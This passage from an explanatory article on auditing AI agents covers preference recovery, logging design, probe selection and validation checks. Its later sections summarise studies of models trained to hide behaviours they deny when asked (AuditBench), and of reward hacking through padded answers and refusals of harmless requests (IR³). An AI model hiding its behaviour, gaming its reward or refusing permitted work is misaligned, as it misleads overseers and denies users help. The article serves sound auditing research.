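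When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, the median cost ratios moved by no more than 2.5 per cent. A consistent bias would be more serious. If an agent always understated the chance of a delay by half, the auditor would overestimate its dislike of delays by a factor of two.

Putting a probability in the prompt changed more than the models' beliefs, because they also acted as if deferring had become more costly, even when they had supplied the probability themselves. An auditor who assumed that only beliefs had changed would predict the benefit by updating the probabilities and keeping the fitted costs, but these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits. Predictions that also used the new costs had a correlation of 0.75, although part of that improvement is automatic, because the new costs came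 from the same decisions they helped to predict. It is therefore safer to ask for the agent's expectations in a separate conversation and leave the decision prompt unchanged.

The method also assumes that the agent acts on the beliefs it states. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested this more directly with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that had to collect a key and reach a goal in a small grid. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the model's beliefs about its position and progress from its internal activations, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much the model valued each state. The *belief–action gap* is the value the model loses by not taking the best action according to these beliefs and values.

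Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The gap was just as large in the decisions where the probes had correctly identified the state, so misread positions don't explain it. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still tried to move in that direction.

The size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which were not very accurate. They predicted 29.2 per cent of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four moves. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from errors in the inferred preferences. The wall examples don't depend on those estimates, but Okcu and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

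An auditor can test whether an agent's stated expectations affect its choices by changing the facts behind them. For example, they could lower a supplier's advertised on-time rate from 95 to 80 per cent and see whether the agent's estimate and its insurance purchases both change. If only the estimate changes, using it to calculate how much the agent values avoiding delays would give a misleading answer.

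### Logging the information that a decision needs

A well-designed experiment can still fail if the log leaves out what distinguishes the possible explanations for a choice. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two travellers whose agents book the same hotel. One traveller wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. The bookings look identical, so the hotel can't learn from them whether to invest in soundproofing or transport.

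In a numerical version, there are two types of user, and agents choose the first of two products 80 per cent of the time for both types. A planned change to the product would make the first type worse off by 0.3 and the second better off by 0.5. If w is the share of users of the second type, the average benefit is −0.3 + 0.8w. But the split in the log is 80 to 20 whatever w is, so the average benefit could be anything from −0.3 to 0.5, and more bookings would not narrow that range.

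If agents for the second type instead choose the first product 79 per cent of the time, an auditor with unlimited data could determine w from the log. But with 10,000 bookings and equal numbers of both types, the standard error of w would still be about 0.4. More data would eventually work here, although a different kind of observation would probably be more efficient. In the first case, the auditor needs a different kind of observation because more data wouldn't help. The same reasoning applies to an agent's own preferences, with rival reward functions in place of user types.

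Gupta studied the problem using 4,800 requests to two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. The models chose travel, cloud computing or office software products for four types of invented user, each with explicit preference weights. The log recorded only the type of product chosen, with or without a rough description of the context. Gupta then tried to work out which of two product improvements would benefit a mixed group of users more. All 36 intervals included zero, so none showed which improvement was better. Mini chose the best product 73 per cent of the time and Nano 56 per cent, but greater accuracy didn't help, since every interval still included zero for a simulated agent that always chose the best product.

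In a follow-up, the models correctly reported which of the user's four weights was the largest in every case. With the same number of observations, these reports settled three of nine comparisons for each model, while the logged choices settled none. A simple program that read the weights from the input settled seven of nine. The program did better because the analysis no longer had to allow for possible errors in the models' reports, whose rate it could estimate only from a limited number of test cases.

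This evidence is narrow because one independent researcher ran the study on synthetic tasks and designed the follow-up after seeing the first results. The intervals were deliberately conservative, and the log omitted the full menus, so a better log of choices might have settled some comparisons. The follow-up recovered only information already in the requests. Still, if a user's preferences arrive as structured data, the operator should save them instead of trying to infer them from purchases or asking the agent to repeat them.

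Gupta also recommends recording which version of a test produced each choice. Suppose agents for one type of user always choose the first listed product in version 1 and the second in version 2, while agents for the other type do the opposite. An auditor who knows the version can identify the user's type from a single choice. If the operator pools equal numbers of runs from each version without recording which version produced them, both types choose each position half the time, and the auditor can't tell them apart from the log. An auditor who swaps the order of options or varies a notice therefore has to save that setting with every choice.

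Gupta also suggests recording separately what the agent did, what the user told it, what the agent inferred and what the user later confirmed. If an agent guesses that its user prefers cheap hotels and then books one, a log that mixes these categories could make the guess look like an instruction.

### Where to spend a limited testing budget

Auditors usually have an existing log and can afford only a limited number of new runs. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, choose these runs, which they call probes, to fill gaps in the log. They look for state–action pairs that the agent under test will visit often but that an older agent's log rarely contains. They measure the mismatch by

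Ψ = Σ d(s,a)² / q(s,a), summing over all states and actions.

Here d(s,a) is the share of the tested agent's steps that fall on the state-action pair (s,a), with later steps discounted, and q(s,a) is the pair's share in the combined log and probes. If d and q are equal for every pair, Ψ = 1. The upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of trajectories.

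Suppose the new agent spends half its steps on printers and half on paper, but the log is 95 per cent paper. Ψ is then 0.25/0.95 + 0.25/0.05 = 5.26. Doubling the log with the same mix halves the error limit. Adding the same number of probes with 95 per cent of their steps on printers instead reduces Ψ to 1 and the error limit to less than a tenth of its original value.

Probes can't start from every state, because an agent can't check out with a printer it hasn't added to the basket. Li and colleagues therefore consider only patterns of state visits that some policy could produce. Their method runs a batch of probes, updates its estimates of how states follow one another, and designs the next batch. It estimated performance more accurately than the alternatives in a grid world, a simulated lunar landing and a driving study based on real traffic logs. None of these tests involved a language-model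 agent.

The method estimates how much reward a known policy will earn, using a log that already contains the rewards, and doesn't recover a reward function from behaviour. An auditor who wants to learn an agent's preferences can use the same cycle of testing and redesign, but should favour probes where the remaining reward functions disagree most about what the agent will do. For example, a change that makes B end the task may never occur in normal use, but it distinguishes the true anchor from the wrong one in about a dozen runs.

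## Checking a recovered preference

A poor fit to the original log shows that something is wrong with the model, but a good fit isn't evidence for the fitted reward over others that differ from it only by reward shaping, because each logged action has the same probability under all of them.

An auditor can learn more by simulating an agent with known rewards, by training a known preference into a real model, or by predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment. Each of these checks is harder to carry out than the one before it, but rules out more errors.

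### Simulating an agent with known rewards

The auditor picks a set of rewards, computes the choice probabilities they imply, and draws choices from those probabilities to create an artificial log. The auditor then runs the estimation on this log and checks whether it returns the original rewards. Researchers call this check *parameter recovery*.

The artificial log should match the real one in size and available options. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), which studies how drivers learn about routes, describes 100 artificial data sets, each with the same 83 people and 20 choices per person as the real data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), simulated participants go through the same maps and traffic scenes as the real ones, in the same order. For a purchasing agent, the auditor would replay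 the logged requests, search results and prices.

Suppose next-day delivery always costs $15 more. A simulated agent with weights of −0.1 per dollar and 2 for next-day delivery then chooses it with log-odds of 0.5, and so does one with weights of −0.2 and 3.5. The estimates will therefore be scattered over many such pairs. Before paying to run the real agent, the auditor learns that the surcharge has to vary.

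Recovery usually gets harder as the number of weights grows. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovery tests for utility functions with one to nine parameters. With seven, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.63, so the true values explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The search can also stop without finding the best-fitting weights. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a study of language-model agents, therefore refitted each simulated data set 15 times, with different starting points and splits of the data.

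Some parameters may be recoverable when others aren't. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used simulations to test a logit model of choices under uncertainty. The model accurately recovered how closely choices followed expected value (the inverse of the noise scale σ). It recovered beliefs and utilities only weakly, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed their intervals by less than 1 per cent.

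Helzner also used *simulation-based calibration*, which checks whether intervals contain the true value as often as they should. The model passed even where the data contained little information about beliefs and utilities. This can happen because a procedure that ignored the log and always returned the analyst's starting assumptions would also pass, as long as the simulated values came from those assumptions. An auditor should therefore also check how much the data narrowed the intervals.

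Successful recovery shows that the method works on an agent that fits the model's assumptions, but not that the real agent fits them. If the auditor simulates the two-step tree with an anchor reward of 0 and assumes 0 when fitting, the recovery will succeed whatever the real agent's anchor reward is. The auditor learns more by also simulating agents that break the assumptions, for example with a different anchor reward, and measuring how far the estimates move.

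The foresight study shows a similar problem with noise. Simulated drivers whose choices became noisier near another vehicle could look as if they had changed how far ahead they planned. An agent that becomes more erratic late in a long task might look as if it had stopped planning.

### Planting a preference in a real model

Training a known preference into a language model makes the test more realistic, because the choices come from a real model with its own position effects and sensitivity to wording. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 (8B), which had a risk aversion β of 0.0091 before training. They chose two target values of β, one of them close to risk-neutral. For each training menu, they calculated the log-odds for a chooser with the target β, then adjusted the model until its own log-odds matched. They estimated β on menus not used in training.

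| Target β | Recovered β | Standard error | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | −13% |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | +1.3% |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the recovered values, well outside those intervals. The differences hardly matter in practice. In the earlier example of a riskier and a safer portfolio, replacing the higher target with the recovered value changes the predicted probability of choosing the riskier one from 52.0 to 51.1 per cent.

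However, the test was easier than auditing an ordinary model. Training and estimation used the same utility formula, so the result doesn't show how the estimator would handle a preference of a different shape, such as a refusal to accept any standard deviation above 40. The trained models were also far less noisy, with the noise scale σ falling from about 26 percentage points of return to 1.0 for the lower target and 1.4 for the higher one.

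Recovering the planted weight also doesn't guarantee good predictions on longer menus. Buchanan and Foster's final training objective penalised several kinds of inconsistency, including position effects and changes in the odds after adding a worse option. An earlier objective without most of these penalties produced a model whose β also matched the lower target. But that model scored only 0.355 on the added-option test, which corresponds to a 4.6-fold change in the odds between the original two portfolios.

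An auditor also has to confirm that the training worked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, which they don't admit to when asked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, with the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If an auditor failed to recover a preference from one of the other six, the training might be at fault rather than the method.

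How the preference was planted matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations. A method that recovers preferences planted in one way may therefore miss those planted in another. It would make sense to use several kinds of training, and to have one person plant the preference and another estimate it without knowing the target.

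### Predicting choices in a changed environment

The auditor still has to test the reward recovered from the agent under audit, since simulation and planting do not. The auditor writes down what the agent should do in an altered task if that reward is right, then runs the agent in the task and checks whether these predictions match its behavior better than a copied policy's do. The table adds a copied policy's predictions to the earlier predictions of how often the agent takes action B in the two-step tree.

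| Candidate | Original task | One better final option loses 1 | B ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 70.3% | 63.4% | 26.9% |
| Rewards with the wrong anchor | 70.3% | 63.4% | 73.1% |
| Copied policy | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Lowering the reward of a final option can't expose the wrong anchor. It is also a weak way to tell the true rewards from the copy, because 63.4 and 70.3 per cent are so close that reaching odds of 20 to 1 would typically take about 270 runs. If B ends the task, about eight runs are enough to separate the true rewards from the copy. The wrong rewards then do slightly worse than the copy, so whether a recovered reward beats imitation depends on which reward the auditor recovered.

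*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, shows why the measure of success also matters. New policies trained on recovered rewards reached unfamiliar destinations in about 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.9 per cent for random moves. But a policy trained on an imitation method's score, which only measures how closely moves resemble the recorded ones, reached them in 61.7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Reaching the destination therefore didn't show that a method had recovered what the ships' operators cared about.

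The methods ranked differently when judged by how realistic their routes looked. A form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning came closest to the real routes, at 0.77 times their length. Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, one of the two that scored 59 per cent, produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. Similarly, an auditor of a purchasing agent should compare which items it buys and what it pays, because many different preferences would lead it to complete the order.

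When demonstrations are hard to collect, an auditor can record the agent in only a few environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose them. The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks those that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transferred. An auditor using such a method should keep at least one environment out of the estimation to test the predictions on.

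A correct prediction supports the recovered reward only for the kind of change tested. For example, an agent may respond as predicted to a higher delivery charge but not to a new supplier.

### Reconstructing what training rewarded

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these checks on language models trained with human feedback. In this kind of training, a *reward model* learns from people's judgements to score responses, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. The language model may learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. Beigi and colleagues tried to reconstruct the reward from the language model's responses and then find which parts of the reward were responsible for hacking.

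In one experiment, researchers started from Llama-2-7B and used five published reward models, so they knew the true reward in each case. For every prompt, they collected one response from the trained model and four from the model before training. They trained a separate network to score each response so that a softmax over the five scores would pick out the trained model's response.

This works because training raises a response's probability more when its reward is higher, as in the log-ratio formula. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of another from 0.04 to 0.02. The ratios of new to old probability are 3 and 0.5. If one response came from the trained model and the other from the model before training, the probability that the first came from the trained model is 3/3.5, or 86 per cent. As in McFadden's sampling method, the analyst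 doesn't have to sum over all possible responses.

The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. Both rewards scored the same response higher in 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 chose the new model's responses over those of the model under study in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would indicate no overall preference.

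In a separate comparison, a model trained to imitate the responses won 38.5 per cent of the time, and one trained on the reconstructed reward won 48.1 per cent. DPO, which learns from the same contrast without a separate reward network, won 49.6 per cent. Training on the reconstructed reward therefore did better than imitation, but the test used the original task, so it doesn't show how well the reward would predict behaviour under new conditions.

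The study used a *sparse autoencoder* to look inside the reward. This is a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a small number of active features. Each feature adds or subtracts a known amount from the reward. The study flagged a feature if its average contribution on hacked responses was more than two standard deviations above normal.

They tested three hacks. The first was over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, where the reward score rose while a better measure of quality lagged behind. The others were long-winded answers and refusals of harmless requests. For long-winded answers, the method found 22 features, which fell into groups such as restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. For refusals, it found 19, including stock refusal phrases and hedging.

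The table shows how well three scores detected hacked responses, measured by the chance that each score ranked a hacked response above a normal one. The simple rule was specific to each hack, such as response length for long answers.

| Hack | Score from the original reward model | Simple rule | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long-winded answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
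| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The abstract also gives a precision above 90 per cent, but no table in the paper supports that figure. The reported areas under the precision–recall curve, a related measure, were 0.78 to 0.84.

The most effective repair overall was to retrain the model with a penalty on the flagged features. This cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the best competing method. Correct refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. The gap between the imperfect reward and the better measure fell from 1.86 to 0.41, compared with 1.08 for the best competing method. The share of responses that were both longer and worse than alternatives fell from 42 to 16 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the best competing method.

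Beigi and colleagues knew beforehand which hacks to look for. Their method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of a hack before it can flag any features, which they list as a limitation. An auditor who suspects that an agent pads its answers could use it to find out how, but it wouldn't reveal a hack nobody had thought of. The study covered only single written responses, so its results don't directly apply to agents that take many actions.

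Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, also compare responses from before and after training, but estimate a whole distribution of rewards instead of one. If the plausible rewards score a response differently, the auditor knows not to rely on the estimate there. The distribution should narrow as more data come in. If it widens instead, the new data may conflict with the old, or the model may be wrong. They tested this mainly on a model trained to write less toxic text, and found that retraining on the average recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as retraining on the true reward.

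Their calculation approximates the distribution by treating the weights as independent. It therefore can't represent a trade-off like the one Helzner found between beliefs and utilities, and may make the result look more certain than it is.

### Following trade-offs through training

An auditor can also check whether estimated preferences change as expected when something known changes. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025), using a psychological model of polite speech. Each question gave someone's real opinion of something, such as a friend's cake, as a rating from one to five stars. The language model chose one of eight things to say, such as "not amazing".

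The psychological model is another logit model. The value of a remark is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Another parameter describes that balance, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights and this parameter from the language models' choices.

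Instructing models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or kind shifted the estimates in the expected directions, and more strongly than it had for people. A small amount of reasoning moved the projected balance towards informativeness by 0.23. On held-out responses, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. Random parameters are a weak baseline, and a rival model of politeness would have been a harder test.

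They then followed two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through training on human or synthetic feedback. They trained each model with two feedback data sets and two training algorithms, giving eight combinations in all. The estimated weights changed most in the first quarter of this training. Data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on information, while data that emphasised harmlessness generally led to a higher weight on kindness.

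The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and training on the same data did not make the two converge. An auditor therefore cannot reliably predict a finished model's preferences from the feedback data. The evidence is limited because each model went through the feedback data only once at this stage. The two algorithms may also have looked more alike than they are, since the reward model used by one of them was trained partly on both data sets.

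These results show that the estimates respond sensibly to known changes, but not that the three goals are the right ones. Murthy and colleagues point out that a model built to describe people may leave out whatever best describes a language model. The study also offers no evidence about longer tasks, because each choice was a single answer from a fixed list.

### A specimen audit report

This invented audit is of the purchasing agent with a 40-item catalogue. The estimated weights are −0.10 per dollar and 2.0 for next-day delivery, so the agent would pay up to $20 for it. At a surcharge of $30, the log-odds of choosing next-day delivery are 2 − 3 = −1, a probability of 26.9 per cent. The copied policy predicts 50 per cent, the rate at the highest surcharge in the log.

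| Part of the audit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | How much will the agent pay for next-day delivery? Does it like buying printers? |
| Agent | One model version, with fixed instructions and tools and a decoding temperature of 1 |
| Log | 10,000 orders in a simulated shop, with delivery surcharges from $5 to $20 and listings in random order |
| Option set | At each step, the listings in view plus checking out, with at most five items per order |
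| State summary | The request, the number of items in the basket, whether they include a printer, the money left and the listings in view |
| Assumptions | Logit choices with σ = 1 and γ = 1. Rewards of separate items add up. Checking out is worth 0, or between −3 and 0 if the user asked for a printer and the agent hasn't added one |
| Compatible values of delivery | $17 to $23 (95 per cent interval). Two other wordings of the request gave estimates of $18 and $24 |
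| Compatible rewards for adding a printer | −2 to 1, depending on how bad the agent considers it to check out without a requested printer |
| Simulated agents | Passed. In 100 artificial logs with delivery worth $20, the average estimate was $20.20 and 94 intervals contained the true value |
| Planted preference | Passed for an open-weight stand-in only. Planted values of $10 and $40 came back as $11 and $38 |
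| Changed environment | Passed. At a $30 surcharge, the agent chose next-day delivery in 58 of 200 runs (29 per cent). The reward predicted 27 per cent and the copied policy 50 per cent |
| Unresolved | With room for one more item and no request for a printer, the odds of adding one over checking out could be anywhere from 7.4 to 1 against to 2.7 to 1 in favour. The next test should use such requests |
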